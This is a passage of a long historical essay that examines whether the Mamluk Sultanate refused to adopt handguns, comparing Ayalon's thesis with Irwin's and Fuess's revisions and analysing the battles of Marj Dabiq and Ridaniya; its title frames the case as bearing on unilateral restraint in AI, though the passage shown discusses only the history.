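# The Mamluks and firearms as an argument against unilateral restraint in AI

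## The Mamluk army and Ayalon's explanation of its defeat

The Mamluk Sultanate ruled Egypt, Syria and the Red Sea coast of Arabia from 1250 until the Ottoman Empire conquered it in 1517. Cavalrymen who had entered the country as slaves formed the core of its army and also governed it. In *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, David Ayalon (1956) argued that they brought about their own defeat by refusing to carry handguns. His account is relevant to current arguments about artificial intelligence because the Mamluks seem to be a historical case of unilateral restraint, meaning a choice by one party to forgo or slow a technology that its rivals remain free to pursue. Whether they are such a case depends on whether they refused anything, what they refused, and why they lost.

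The Arabic word *mamluk* means "one owned". In military use, as Carl Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, it meant a slave trained for war. Muslim rulers had relied on such soldiers since the ninth century because they believed that men who owed everything to their master would stay loyal to him, though they were often wrong. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, imported more than a thousand Turkish slaves from the steppe as his bodyguard. In the struggle that followed his death, a coup brought the mamluks to power.

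Petry reproduces a description of the system by Ibn Khaldun, the North African historian who spent his last decades in Cairo. Slave merchants brought the recruits to Egypt in batches. Government buyers inspected them and bid the price above their value, then lodged them in barracks, where teachers drilled them in the Qur'an and then in archery, fencing, riding and the use of the lance and sword. Once trained, the young men received their freedom, higher pay and grants of revenue from land. The most successful became emirs, the regime's senior officers, and a few became sultan. By the late Middle Ages most of them were Circassians from the Caucasus.

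The skills of the mounted warrior, called *furusiyya*, took years to learn and set a mamluk apart from everyone he ruled. He could not pass his rank on to his sons, the *awlad al-nas*, who were free-born and stood lower in the army. Each generation of the elite therefore had to come from abroad, at great expense. Plague and a weakening economy made that harder, and Albrecht Fuess, in the journal *The Memory of Arabs* (2020), cites an estimate that the number of elite horsemen fell from 12,000 in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth.

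Besides the awlad al-nas, the army also included the troopers of the *halqa*, an older corps of lower standing, as well as North Africans, Egyptian peasants and black slaves. For large campaigns the emirs raised Bedouin, Kurds and Turkomans, sometimes by press gang, and foot archers from the highlands of Palestine and Lebanon.

On 24 August 1516 the Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated this army at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria. The Mamluk sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, died in the battle, and Syria and Palestine fell within weeks. His successor, Tumanbay, made a stand at Ridaniya, outside Cairo, in January 1517 and also lost. The Ottomans hanged him in April.

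### Early cannon, late handguns

Ayalon (1914–1998) taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and had begun as a lexicographer. Reuven Amitai (1999), in the obituary *David Ayalon, 1914–1998*, traces his method to that training. Ayalon asked what a term meant to the people who used it, and looked for patterns in details scattered across the chronicles. This method suited the study of firearms because the vocabulary is ambiguous. Arabic writers used the word *naft* for both gunpowder and naphtha, the burning liquid also known as Greek fire. For a long time they also used the same terms for cannon and handguns.

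Ayalon's first chapter shows how early the Mamluks took up gunpowder. The earliest reported cannon are on the walls of the fortress of Kerak in 1342 and the citadel of Damascus in 1352, but both reports come from historians who wrote long after the event. Ibn Kathir, who lived at the time and described the siege of Kerak at great length, mentions catapults but no cannon. Ayalon therefore treated both reports as possible anachronisms. He trusted the encyclopaedist al-Qalqashandi, who saw a cannon of copper and lead fire a great ball at Alexandria, probably between 1365 and 1368. He also trusted the chroniclers who record that an emir fired on his opponents near the Cairo citadel in December 1366. The sources hardly mention cannon for the next fifteen or twenty years. Cannon then figure prominently in the sieges of the civil war of 1389–90, and after that they became one of the most common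 weapons in the realm.

By this reckoning the Mamluks had cannon more than forty years after Europe and about sixty years before the first Ottoman report that Ayalon considered authentic. Their lead over the Ottomans may have been only about a decade, since Fuess puts the first Ottoman use of cannon at a siege of Dubrovnik in 1378. Robert Irwin, in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Sultanate Reconsidered* (2004), rejects Ayalon's main conclusion but accepts that the Mamluks had cannon first, and thinks that much of the chronology and terminology in Ayalon's book will never need replacing. He does correct Ayalon's belief that the Mamluks stopped using naphtha in war around the end of the Crusades, since the garrison of Damascus burned down a siege tower with it in 1400. Ayalon also found no mention of Mamluk artillery in the wars of Sultan Qaytbay, who reigned from 1468 to 1496. Irwin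 points to an account by a judge who served with the army, in which Mamluk guns bombarded the town of Ayntab for nine days in 1471 until it surrendered.

In a note to the same chapter, Ayalon wrote that from about the middle of the fifteenth century the Mamluks could see the revolutionary nature of firearms "quite clearly". This matters for the use of the story as a warning, because on his account the Mamluks understood what guns could do and still declined to use them themselves.

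The weapon was the handgun, or arquebus. Nobody at that time could load one on horseback, and guns that a rider could fire from the saddle appeared only in the sixteenth century. A mamluk who took up the handgun had to dismount, and most of what he had spent his youth learning was of little use on foot. Amitai, summarizing the thesis in a passage that Irwin quotes, says that this would have turned the mamluks into infantrymen, against their whole training and vocation.

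A mamluk who took up the gun risked his position as well as his pride. According to Fuess, an archer in the early sixteenth century needed years of practice, while a soldier with a gun needed about a week. A mamluk's pay, land revenue and claim to govern all rested on a skill that very few people had, and they became hard to justify if he fought with a weapon that any recruit could master in a week. Cannon did not threaten his position in this way, because a few specialists could operate them from a citadel wall while the mamluks continued to fight on horseback. The Ottomans also had less difficulty adopting guns, because their Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, already fought on foot with bows and kept their place in the army when they switched to guns.

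The sultans still needed men with handguns. According to Ayalon, they recruited them late, in small numbers, and from among people with little standing to lose. He dated the first unambiguous use of the handgun in the sultanate to 1490, when Qaytbay offered extra pay to soldiers who would learn to shoot it. That date is probably too late, because Irwin cites a marksman who performed with a gun in Cairo in 1424 and a Burgundian traveller who saw small arquebuses in the escort of a pilgrim caravan in Syria in the early 1430s. Irwin calls Ayalon's whole account a "Toynbean" model, after the historian Arnold Toynbee, who explained the fall of civilisations by their failure to respond to a challenge. Ayalon's own subtitle was *A Challenge to a Medieval Society*. He considered other obstacles to the adoption of firearms, but gave the most weight to what he called a "socio-psychological antagonism".

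### The evidence for a refusal

Part of Ayalon's evidence is that the regime returned to its traditional training just when guns were becoming important. Al-Ghawri (reigned 1501–1516) revived the furusiyya exercises and built a new training ground for them. Reviving lance drill while a neighbour equipped infantry with guns does look like defending a way of life, but al-Ghawri was also casting cannon in the same years, as Ayalon himself described, so the exercises cannot by themselves prove hostility to gunpowder. Irwin adds the case of Faraj, an early fifteenth-century sultan whose furusiyya the chroniclers praised above that of any other sultan, and who was also among the keenest users of artillery. Irwin also finds little sign of a code of chivalry in the furusiyya manuals, which deal with practical skills.

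The choice of who received handguns is better evidence. Qaytbay's gunmen of 1490 were awlad al-nas and other soldiers from outside the elite. His son al-Nasir Muhammad, who succeeded him in 1496, relied on a unit of black slaves. Al-Ghawri later drew the Fifth Corps, an infantry unit with handguns, from awlad al-nas, Turkomans, Persians and others. Ayalon discussed the black slave arquebusiers and the Fifth Corps separately, and the pattern he saw in them is real. The royal mamluks, who belonged to the sultan and were his best cavalry, did not carry handguns in any of these units.

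The fate of the black gunmen appears to support Ayalon's explanation. In 1497 rebel emirs twice besieged the young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad in the Cairo citadel, and both times the gunmen helped him win. He began to parade through the city with them marching in front. According to the chronicler Ibn al-Himsi, whose story Fuess retells, in February 1498 the sultan let their commander, Faraj Allah, wear clothes and headgear reserved for the military elite and marry a white Circassian slave girl. The mamluks took up arms and killed Faraj Allah and 50 of his 500 men, losing two of their own. The sultan's advisers then persuaded him to stop arming black slaves with guns, and he promised to sell the survivors to the Turkomans.

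Ayalon's theory would lead us to expect this when men with guns begin to rise. Fuess instead sees a rift between the new infantry and the established horsemen, in which race played a part and both sides were competing for the same money. The details partly support Fuess. The mamluks had tolerated the gunmen through two sieges, and were provoked by a uniform and a marriage. One of the rebel emirs of 1497 had hired an Italian cannon founder, which suggests that he had no horror of gunpowder. The use of black gunmen also continued after the killings. In August of the same year the governor of Damascus was training a large group of black slaves with firearms, and in 1503 al-Ghawri sent 500 black gunmen to Arabia.

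Fuess's reading is still compatible with part of Ayalon's mechanism, because a contest over money and rank is also a contest over who would benefit if guns became central to the army. The mamluks of Cairo could resist the promotion of the men who carried handguns without despising the weapon itself. Their resistance in 1498 deprived the sultan, at least for a time, of a unit that had twice saved his throne. The episode is good evidence that arming new people was politically dangerous, but it does little to show that the elite thought guns dishonourable.

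### Ibn Zunbul and the speeches against guns

For the dishonour Ayalon depended heavily on one writer, the Egyptian Ibn Zunbul, who told the story of the conquest in a long and dramatic narrative. Ayalon held that this work proved beyond doubt that Ottoman firearms were "by far the most important cause of the Mamluk defeat". It also contains what he needed on motive, because in it the Mamluks explain in their own voices what they have against the gun. One such speech belongs to Kurtbay, an emir whom the Ottomans had captured. (The governor of Damascus who trained gunmen in 1498 was also called Kurtbay, but he was another man.)

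In another scene a North African brings a gun to al-Ghawri's court and warns the sultan that the Mamluks are doomed unless they adopt it. Al-Ghawri rejects the gun as Christian and says he will keep to the custom of the Prophet. Irwin, who retells the scene in *Ibn Zunbul and the Romance of History* (2006), calls it "surely apocryphal". The answer would certainly be strange, since al-Ghawri cast cannon and raised a regiment of arquebusiers.

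Irwin argues that Ibn Zunbul is an unreliable source. Ibn Zunbul mentions talking with a Spaniard in 1573 or 1574, so he is very unlikely to have been an adult at al-Ghawri's court, though some scholars have supposed he was. Irwin guesses that he was born around 1500 in the Nile Delta. He may well have watched Selim enter Cairo, since his description of that day is vivid and realistic. But he made his living telling fortunes and interpreting dreams, for much of his life in the service of an Ottoman governor, and he seems to have written the book to be performed aloud. Its dialogue is invented, it exists in several versions, and some of its events would require telepathy or magic. Irwin regards the officers' speeches against firearms as plainly fictitious. He thinks that Ibn Zunbul, who sympathized with the Mamluks, used the guns to excuse their defeat.

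Scholars disagree about the genre of Ibn Zunbul's book. Irwin calls it a historical novel. Michael Cooperson, in a review of *Writing and Representation in Medieval Islam*, the volume that contains Irwin's essay, prefers to call it a romance, though he agrees that Ibn Zunbul made up things about real people. Tamara Ryzhenkova, in *The Ottoman-Mamluk War of 1516–1517* (2021), is more willing to treat it as history. She counts it among three detailed contemporary Arabic accounts of the conquest, and stresses that Ibn Zunbul admired the Mamluks as knights but had to admit that they could not withstand Ottoman firearms.

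That admission is weaker support for Ayalon than it seems, even if we take Ibn Zunbul at his word. As Irwin points out, Ibn Zunbul gave more weight to traitors in the Mamluk ranks than to guns, and more still to God's decree that the dynasty should end. His book is useful evidence of how Egyptians explained the defeat half a century later, but not of what an emir thought of the handgun in 1516.

Without Ibn Zunbul, Ayalon loses most of his direct testimony about motive, but his pattern still holds, because the handguns did go to men of low standing. Irwin accepts this but thinks it was a sensible way to use an army that already had superb mounted archers. *Mounted Archery and Firearms*, an essay in the journal *Vulcan*, points out that Ayalon credited the Ottoman victory mainly to firearms but never examined the technology of the bow or the gun, so he never asked whether Mamluk archery was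 the inferior weapon.

These doubts came long after the book had become well known. Ayalon was the leading historian in the field when he wrote it, and Irwin says it influenced, among others, the Mamluk specialists P. M. Holt and Carl Petry, the historian of Islamic civilisation Marshall Hodgson, and the military historian John Keegan. Such readers spread the thesis well beyond people who could check its Arabic sources.

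The popular version of Ayalon's explanation is cruder than the original. An article on HistoryNet, first printed in *Military History* in April 2006, says that the Mamluks resisted both artillery and arquebuses as "insulting and dishonorable". It omits Ayalon's distinction between the two weapons and the century and a half in which the Mamluks had used cannon. It also quotes Ibn Zunbul as a historian, without any caution about his reliability, for the claim that every Ottoman cannon at Marj Dabiq killed fifty, sixty or a hundred men.

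## Later historians' case that the Mamluks wanted guns and lacked them

Irwin and Fuess argue, against Ayalon, that the Mamluks' difficulty with firearms was supply and had little to do with the elite's feelings about guns. In their view, the sultans were keen on firearms and gave them to the soldiers who could make best use of them, but never had enough.

### Guns in the wars of 1471–72 and 1485–91

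Ayalon found no mention of artillery in his sources for Qaytbay's wars and took this as a sign that the sultan was indifferent to it. He used two chronicles for one of these wars, against Shah Siwar, a rebel prince in southern Anatolia with secret Ottoman backing. Irwin relies instead on Ibn Aja, a judge who was a confidant of the Mamluk commander, Yashbak min Mahdi.

The pace of the campaign that Ibn Aja describes depended on artillery. On his way north in 1471, Yashbak stopped at Marj Dabiq to wait for his guns. After Ayntab surrendered, the Mamluks stored their gunpowder there. Another of their generals knocked down a tower at Adana with cannon fire, then had to send for more powder to finish the siege. Yashbak took two cannon from a castle of Shah Siwar's that had surrendered, apparently without a shot, and used them against Zamanti, the prince's last stronghold. Zamanti's surrender in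 June 1472 ended the war.

The Cairo chronicler Ibn Iyas, one of Ayalon's two sources, mentions no artillery in this war. Irwin thinks that Ibn Iyas, as a civilian in Cairo, missed such things, and that chroniclers with literary ambitions avoided new technical words. The chronicles also omit the luxury carpet industry that seems to have grown up in Cairo in the same period, so any argument from their silence is weak. However, Ibn Aja's account does not show that the Mamluks could use guns in open battle, because Shah Siwar never offered one. It does show them using cannon in sieges, but Ayalon had not denied that they did so.

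The second war, from 1485 to 1491, was against the Ottomans themselves, for control of Cilicia, the plain around Adana and Tarsus. The Mamluk army crossed the passes from Syria and cast cannon at its camp at Ayas, as Mamluk armies usually did before going further into Anatolia. It besieged Adana with these guns and older stone-throwing engines. An Ottoman relief force disabled some of the cannon before the Mamluks crushed it. In 1488 the Ottomans tried to close the coastal road with cannon mounted on ships. They decimated the Mamluk vanguard, but a storm then wrecked or scattered the fleet. The Mamluks then won a cavalry battle near Adana in which, according to Irwin, firearms seem to have played no significant part. Two years later Qaytbay sent his newly trained arquebusiers north, with camels to carry them, in an army that sacked the suburbs of Kayseri.

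The Ottomans made peace in 1491. Irwin counts the war as a Mamluk victory, while Fuess calls its outcome "somehow indecisive". The Ottomans left Cilicia, but the Mamluks had to give up its revenues to Mecca and Medina. The historian Shai Har-El, whom Fuess cites, judged that the war exhausted the Mamluks but remained a secondary conflict for the Ottomans. Even so, the mamluks had beaten Ottoman armies in the field, mainly with cavalry, a generation before Marj Dabiq, so an emir who remembered that war had little reason to think his archers were obsolete.

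Irwin and Fuess disagree about whether the Mamluks or the Ottomans were first to use handguns. Irwin holds that the Mamluks made significant use of them before the Ottomans did. Fuess finds no sign that the Mamluks had mobile guns or muskets before the war of 1485–91, when their soldiers first met large numbers of Janissaries with handguns. He regards the Mamluk units that followed as clearly modelled on the Janissaries.

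Neither position fits all the evidence. Irwin cites Western travellers who report that the king of Naples sent Qaytbay a shipload of guns in 1482, and that a mamluk with an arquebus escorted the pilgrim Felix Fabri in Egypt in 1483. So there were some handguns in the country before the war began. But Irwin himself dates the earliest references to Ottoman handguns to 1465 and thinks that Ottoman cannon and arquebuses decided a battle against the Turkoman ruler Uzun Hasan in 1473. Fuess places Janissaries with guns in the line of battle against the Hungarians as early as 1448. Fuess is more likely to be right about organised infantry.

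Fuess's version weakens Ayalon's thesis at least as much as Irwin's does. If he is right, the Mamluks met a rival's gun infantry in or after 1485 and had their own in the field by 1490, a fast response for a society that supposedly could not accept the weapon. The Ottomans also learned from the war. Irwin cites a suggestion that their defeats persuaded Sultan Bayezid II to reform his army and equip it with firearms. The two sides differed in scale. By Fuess's figures, the Janissaries grew from 5,000 men in the mid-fifteenth century to 10,000 at the start of the sixteenth, though many of them still carried bows. The unit of black gunmen that fought for Qaytbay's son had about 500 men.

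### Why the mamluks kept their bows

Irwin and Fuess justify leaving handguns to the infantry by comparing the handgun with the mamluk's own weapon, the composite bow, which was a little over three feet long and made of layers of horn and sinew.

| | Composite bow | Handgun, about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Shots per minute | Six | One or two (Irwin); one at most (Fuess) |
| Range | Up to 500 yards | Shorter |
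| Accuracy | Better | Worse |
| Effect on armour | Pierced plate at 50 yards | Little penetrating power (Irwin); more than an arrow (Fuess) |
| Use from the saddle | Yes | No |
| Training | Years | About a week |

The range of 500 yards must be close to a maximum. The two historians contradict each other on armour, the one point in battle where the gun might have had the advantage. Irwin thinks guns with real penetrating power became common only with the heavier musket of the late sixteenth century. But both historians agree that the bow was far superior in rate of fire and mobility.

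Suppose a sultan had a thousand handguns and a thousand mounted archers, who could shoot about 6,000 arrows a minute. If he dismounted the archers and gave them the guns, they would fire at most 2,000 shots a minute, and he would lose a cavalry force that had taken years to train. If he gave the guns to a thousand townsmen instead, he would have the same gunfire after a week's training and still have his archers. A sultan therefore gained most by giving handguns to men who could not otherwise fight well. Irwin wrote that taking horse archers out of the saddle to carry guns would have been "a regressive step".

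Other armies were also slow to give up older weapons. France replaced the crossbow with the arquebus only in 1567, and most of the Janissaries at the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571 seem to have been archers. Irwin also cites a study of the Crimean Tatars' seventeenth-century wars against the Poles and Russians, which found that horse archers usually had the advantage over infantry with muskets.

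Barton Hacker's *Mounted Archery and Firearms* (2015) examines both weapons as part of what Hacker calls the "social technology" of Muslim military slavery. This framing is useful because the bow and the institution depended on each other. Buying boys abroad and drilling them for years made sense as a way to produce mounted archers, but very little sense as a way to produce men with handguns.

This also exposes a gap in the argument from efficiency. The argument shows that the sultans were right not to retrain the mamluks they already had, but not that they were right to keep buying new ones when the same money could have paid for infantry. Neither Irwin nor Fuess compares the cost of a mamluk with that of a gunman, so even if each soldier had the right weapon, the army may still have had the wrong mix of soldiers.

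Kenneth Chase's *Firearms* (2003), a history of the weapon around the world up to 1700, suggests that gun infantry grew slowly because early firearms were ineffective against the nomads of the steppe and desert. The states that worried most about nomads therefore had the least use for guns. This explanation requires neither prejudice nor poverty. Western Europe and Japan faced no such enemy and developed firearms fastest. The Ottomans, who faced nomads in the east but not in the west, developed firearms more slowly than western Europe but faster than their neighbours in Egypt and Iran.

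The Mamluk record fits Chase's theory fairly well. Their cannon were mostly for towns and harbours, and one of the main uses of their handguns was against the Portuguese in the Red Sea. The Ottomans, by contrast, faced the Hungarians, who nearly defeated them in 1443–44 with the wagon fort, a line of carts chained together to shelter guns and infantry from cavalry. According to Fuess, the Ottomans had copied it by 1448. Chase's theory is better at explaining why the Mamluks started behind than what they did after 1485, when their most dangerous enemy was no longer nomadic.

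### Copper, saltpetre and gunfounders

Al-Ghawri tried to catch up. He set up a foundry that, after early difficulties, produced cannon from 1511, although some of his guns blew up when tested. The materials were harder to find. In January 1509 an architect working at Aqaba sent him stones that were supposed to contain copper, but when the sultan had them smelted, they yielded almost none. Two years later a man reported finding saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, near Kerak. It was excellent, and al-Ghawri gave him ten dinars and ordered much more of it. Fuess takes both stories from Ibn Iyas, who did record such finds in these years.

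Egypt and Syria lacked most of what a gun industry needed. The Mamluks imported most of their copper from Europe, where the Tyrol was a major source. The best supplies of iron, saltpetre and wood for charcoal were in Anatolia, which the Ottomans controlled. Skilled founders were also scarce. Irwin points out that the Middle East had no tradition of casting church bells and the Ottomans were better placed to hire or enslave European craftsmen.

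This left al-Ghawri dependent on other governments. His envoy spent ten months in Venice in 1506–07, largely to obtain military help, and was still complaining in 1510 that the artillery the Venetians had promised had not arrived. From 1507 the Ottomans sent timber, copper and marines for a joint fleet, which the two powers built at Suez to fight the Portuguese. The fleet won an engagement off India in 1508, but the Portuguese soon destroyed much of it at Diu. After that the Ottomans sent war material regularly. Fuess notes that the Ottoman navy could also cut the northern routes by which the Mamluks obtained metal and slaves. A rival could therefore limit their supply of both cannon and future cavalry.

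Al-Ghawri had rocks from Aqaba smelted in the hope of getting copper, and this evidence that he wanted guns is close to conclusive. It is weaker evidence that a shortage held him back, since the Ottomans themselves made up part of the shortage for several years. It also applies much better to cannon than to handguns, which used far less metal and which merchants could sell ready-made.

Irwin's own chapter contains the best evidence for this objection. The Banu Sakhr, a Bedouin tribe, were attacking Syrian villages with arquebuses as early as 1502–03. In 1527, ten years after the Ottoman conquest, the district of Safad in Palestine alone had an estimated 7,000 muskets, and Italian and French merchants seem to have been exchanging guns for local cotton. Some of this trade may have developed under the Ottomans. But if tribesmen could obtain handguns, a sultan could too, so limited supply alone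 is unlikely to explain why al-Ghawri did not have thousands more gunmen.

Irwin's arguments are also hard to combine, because if the handgun was no better than the bow, a shortage of handguns cannot have harmed the Mamluks very much. Irwin accepts this, and denies that any failure to appreciate firearms contributed significantly to the defeat. Fuess believes that Ottoman firepower overwhelmed the Mamluks, so the shortage matters far more in his account.

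### The sultan's wishes and his soldiers' consent

Irwin concludes that the only prejudice the sultans had about firearms "was a prejudice in their favour". The best reply on Ayalon's behalf is that this is true of the sultans but proves little about the mamluk soldiers. Ayalon wrote about the attitude of "Mamluk military society", and his book also covers Sultan al-Ghawri's cannon-casting. A sultan could want guns badly while the horsemen who kept him in power did not want gunmen to gain money and rank.

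Carl Petry's *Protectors or Praetorians?* (1994) gives some support to this distinction. It presents Qaytbay as a guardian of traditional soldierly values and al-Ghawri as a ruler with little regard for tradition, who made the first real innovations since the regime's founders. Al-Ghawri innovated under the pressure of bankruptcy and constant sedition, which would have made it hard for him to impose a new kind of army on the old one.

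Al-Ghawri's Fifth Corps can support either side. According to Ayalon, its name, *al-tabaqa al-khamisa*, came from its separate payday, which followed the four on which the rest of the army was paid. Al-Ghawri raised the corps to fight the Portuguese and sent it to the Red Sea in 1513. For Irwin and Fuess, the Portuguese threat there is enough to explain the posting. But we would also expect a corps of outsiders with its own payday and a posting far from Cairo if the sultan had to keep his gunmen from alarming his cavalry.

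Ayalon's idea that mamluks thought guns dishonourable is harder to defend. In Europe the nobility competed for command of the artillery, and one of the great jousters of fifteenth-century Burgundy took a wooden fortification with gun ports as his emblem. In Circassia, the homeland of most late mamluks, a visitor reported in 1502 that noblemen rode with guns slung over their backs. A Circassian mamluk entertained Cairo in 1424 by shooting a gun while walking a tightrope. Irwin uses these cases to argue that a military elite hostile to guns would have been unusual.

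Some elites did dislike handling guns, including the cavalry of the Ottomans, who defeated the Mamluks. Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador to Constantinople, reported that the Ottoman commander Rustam Pasha armed his cavalry with muskets for a campaign against Persia in 1552. Many of the riders promptly broke or lost them, complained that the powder dirtied their uniforms, and persuaded him to let them go back to bows and arrows. Nathan Lanan (2010), in *The Ottoman Gunpowder Empire and the Composite Bow*, adds that these horsemen kept to the bow even though they feared the "small muskets" of European cavalry. Thirty-five years after the conquest of Egypt, the Ottoman cavalry felt about guns much as Ayalon thought the mamluks had, so this distaste cannot by itself explain why one empire defeated the other.

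The horsemen's distaste for guns could have more effect in Cairo than in the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman sultan had the Janissaries to carry his guns, whatever his cavalry preferred, but in Cairo the horsemen installed and deposed sultans. Al-Nasir Muhammad had to give up his black gunmen after the killings of February 1498, and he was dead by the end of October. The part of Ayalon's explanation that concerns the mamluks' position, rather than their honour, still holds despite the criticism.

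Recent general histories have not settled the dispute. The index of Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* (2022) has an entry for the Fifth Corps but none for firearms, gunpowder, artillery or cannon. Mustafa Banister's chapter-by-chapter review of the book (2023) does not mention the subject either. Among the specialists, Fuess sides with Irwin and says Ayalon took "the wrong path".

Both explanations fit an army in which the mamluks carried bows and men of lower rank carried handguns, so the evidence does not easily decide between them. If a sultan tried to make the gunmen numerous, well paid and honoured, Ayalon's account implies that the mamluks would resist, while Irwin's implies that they would have no objection in principle. The events of 1498 favour Ayalon, but they concern a single unit. Even if he was right about the resistance, the sultanate did not choose restraint, because its rulers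 wanted more guns and some of their own soldiers obstructed the effort.

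## What decided Marj Dabiq and Ridaniya

The Ottomans may have beaten the Mamluks with guns even if the Mamluks never refused to use them. Ayalon thought Ottoman firearms were by far the main cause of the defeat, and Fuess also thinks superior firepower and tactics overwhelmed the Mamluks. Irwin gives more weight to treachery, the wagon fort and Ottoman numbers, and thinks the Mamluks relied too much on guns at Ridaniya.

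### The two armies in Syria

Al-Ghawri left Cairo in May 1516. His aim remains unclear. He may have wanted only to defend Syria, or he may have hoped to attack Selim's flank if the Ottomans marched against the Safavids, the dynasty that ruled Iran. Irwin collects these estimates of the two armies:

| Estimate from | Force counted | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Winter, modern historian | Whole Mamluk army, at the lowest | 5,000–7,000 |
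| Paolo Giovio, Italian historian | Mamluks only | 13,000 |
| Venetian consul in Alexandria | Mamluks and awlad al-nas leaving Egypt | 15,000 |
| Al-Ghazzi, Syrian writer | Mamluk army leaving Aleppo | 30,000 |
| Thomas Venier, contemporary report | Ottoman army in Egypt, 1517 | 33,000–38,000 |
| Ottoman deserter, in Ibn Iyas | Ottoman army marching on Egypt | 60,000 |
| Ibn Tulun, Damascus chronicler | Ottoman army entering Damascus | 130,000 |
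| Contarini, a Venetian in Cyprus | Ottoman army on its way to Syria | 200,000 |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Al-Ghawri brought 5,000 royal mamluks from Egypt, but they were only the elite of his army, and we do not know how many foot archers, Bedouin, Kurds and Turkomans joined him in Syria. Selim left garrisons in the Syrian cities, so his army was smaller by the time it reached Egypt. Much of the remaining difference comes from hearsay. A spy told the Ottoman grand vizier, Sinan Pasha, that al-Ghawri had left Cairo with 50,000 men. *Osmanlı Zaferlerinin İtici Unsuru Olarak Askeri İstihbaratın Önemi* (Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan, 2022), a study of Ottoman military intelligence, puts the force at 20,000.

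Selim probably had at least twice as many men as the Mamluks. HistoryNet gives 20,000 to 30,000 Mamluks, from Ottoman sources, against 60,000 to 100,000 Ottomans. Ortaylı (2016), in *How did the Ottoman army proceed in Syria 500 years ago?*, reports that some historians give each side 80,000. Equal armies would rule out numbers as a cause, but 80,000 is far more than any Mamluk total in the table. Plagues in 1505 and 1513 had also reduced the number of mamluks.

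Estimates of the Ottoman guns vary just as much. Fuess describes a line of 300 carts with cannon, followed by 10,000 foot soldiers, mostly Janissaries with handguns, and then Selim and his bodyguard, with cavalry on both wings. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan count about 150 guns chained together. Ibn Tulun, who went to see the Ottoman camp outside Damascus that autumn, counted only 30 wagons and 20 "fortresses on wheels". Fuess's number of handguns also looks high, because Venier reported 8,000 Janissaries in Egypt the following year, half of them marksmen and half pikemen.

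Al-Ghawri reportedly took 25 to 30 guns to Syria, probably light ones. He had many more, but in February 1516 he had ordered 200 cannon to Alexandria to meet an Ottoman fleet that never came. An Ottoman inventory of March 1517, cited by Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan, lists about 100 usable guns at Rosetta and more than 90 at Alexandria, together at least six times as many as he took to Syria. Many of the arquebusiers he had raised in Egypt, and perhaps all of them, were away fighting the Portuguese in the Red Sea region. Al-Ghawri was short of guns and gunmen at Marj Dabiq partly because he had sent them to meet other threats.

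He did expect to face artillery. The Venetian consul reported that he took a vast number of camels with their ears stopped up, so that his men could drive them at the Ottoman guns.

### Marj Dabiq, 24 August 1516

The Ottoman order of battle depended on the wagon fort, a barrier of carts chained together. A cannon of the time could fire about ten shots an hour, so gunners in the open could expect to fire only once before charging cavalry reached them. The carts kept the horses out while the gunners and Janissaries reloaded. Meanwhile, the Ottoman cavalry on the wings tried to surround the enemy and drive them towards the guns.

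The Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia under Jan Žižka, used this method in the 1420s, before the Hungarians and then the Ottomans copied it. It was new to Syria, where goods moved by camel and mule and carts of any kind were rare. Ibn Tulun wrote that he had never seen anything like it. Fuess finds it unclear whether the Ottomans had used wagon forts in the war of 1485–91, so al-Ghawri's soldiers may never have faced one.

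The Mamluk cavalry attacked first and came close to winning. According to Ibn Iyas, veterans under Sibay, the governor of Damascus, killed several thousand Ottomans and captured some guns, and Selim thought of retreating. At noon the Mamluks still seemed to have the advantage.

Then the Mamluk army fell into disorder. A rumour spread that al-Ghawri was sparing his recent recruits and leaving the fighting to the veterans, who already resented this. Some of the cavalry stopped to loot Ottoman supplies. Sibay was killed. Khayrbak, the governor of Aleppo and commander of the left wing, led his men off the field and later joined Selim. The sultan, who was about eighty, had some kind of seizure and died.

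Irwin lists Sultan al-Ghawri's death among the causes of the defeat and places it about halfway through the battle. In Ibn Iyas's account, however, al-Ghawri collapsed after an emir told him that the army was beaten and he should flee. If that is right, the rout began before his death, though his death may have completed it.

Drawing mostly on Ottoman chronicles and Turkish scholarship, Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan give a different account of the battle, in which Khayrbak's desertion plays no part. In their version, the chained guns scattered the first Mamluk charge, which had struck the Ottoman left. Al-Ghawri then attacked the weaker right wing. Janissaries with handguns advanced towards his camp, firing as they went, and he called his cavalry back to protect it. As the horsemen withdrew, the Ottoman gunners fired on them and broke them.

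Each version suits the side that told it, since the Mamluks could blame their defeat on treachery and the Ottomans could take credit for their gunfire. Both could be partly true. The guns and carts may have stopped the Mamluk cavalry, and Khayrbak's departure may have made it impossible for the Mamluks to recover.

The type of gun also matters. Ibn Tulun wrote that men firing lead shot drove the Mamluks off, which sounds like handguns. But Irwin points out that Ibn Tulun later describes the same kind of shot as big as a fist and says the Ottomans fired it from guns mounted on wagons. If these were field cannon, the Mamluks were driven off by a weapon they had used themselves for 150 years, and even a complete refusal to use handguns would explain little about this battle. The Ottoman version, in which Janissaries advance, supports Ayalon's argument better on this point.

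The reported losses are hard to reconcile with a massacre by gunfire. Venetian, Rhodian and Ottoman informants put the Ottoman dead at about 15,000 and the Mamluk dead at only 500 to 1,000. If each of 150 cannon had killed at least fifty men, as in Ibn Zunbul's story, the Mamluks would have lost at least 7,500. Some modern tallies put their dead at 7,000 or far more, so this comparison is inconclusive. Irwin accepts the low figure and concludes that the artillery caused more panic than damage and that the line of carts was the real obstacle. The guns could still have been important even if they killed few men, because panic can lose a battle.

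### Ridaniya, 22 January 1517

The new sultan, Tumanbay, had less than five months between the two battles, and he lost part of his remaining army in that time. According to course notes from Ankara University, Sinan Pasha crushed a force under the emir Janbirdi al-Ghazali at Khan Yunis, near Gaza, on 25 December 1516, and Janbirdi reached Cairo with very few men.

Tumanbay responded by collecting guns from all over Egypt. According to Ibn Iyas, he began with just over thirty cannon on carts, and by the eve of the battle he had more than a hundred. He hired 200 Turkoman and North African artillerymen, and he had black slave gunners, European marksmen, and guns on camels. His men dug ditches and put up screens at Ridaniya, outside Cairo. Fuess regards the armed carts as an imitation of the Ottoman wagon fort. It is unlikely that a ruling class with a deep aversion to firearms would have prepared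 for its last battle this way.

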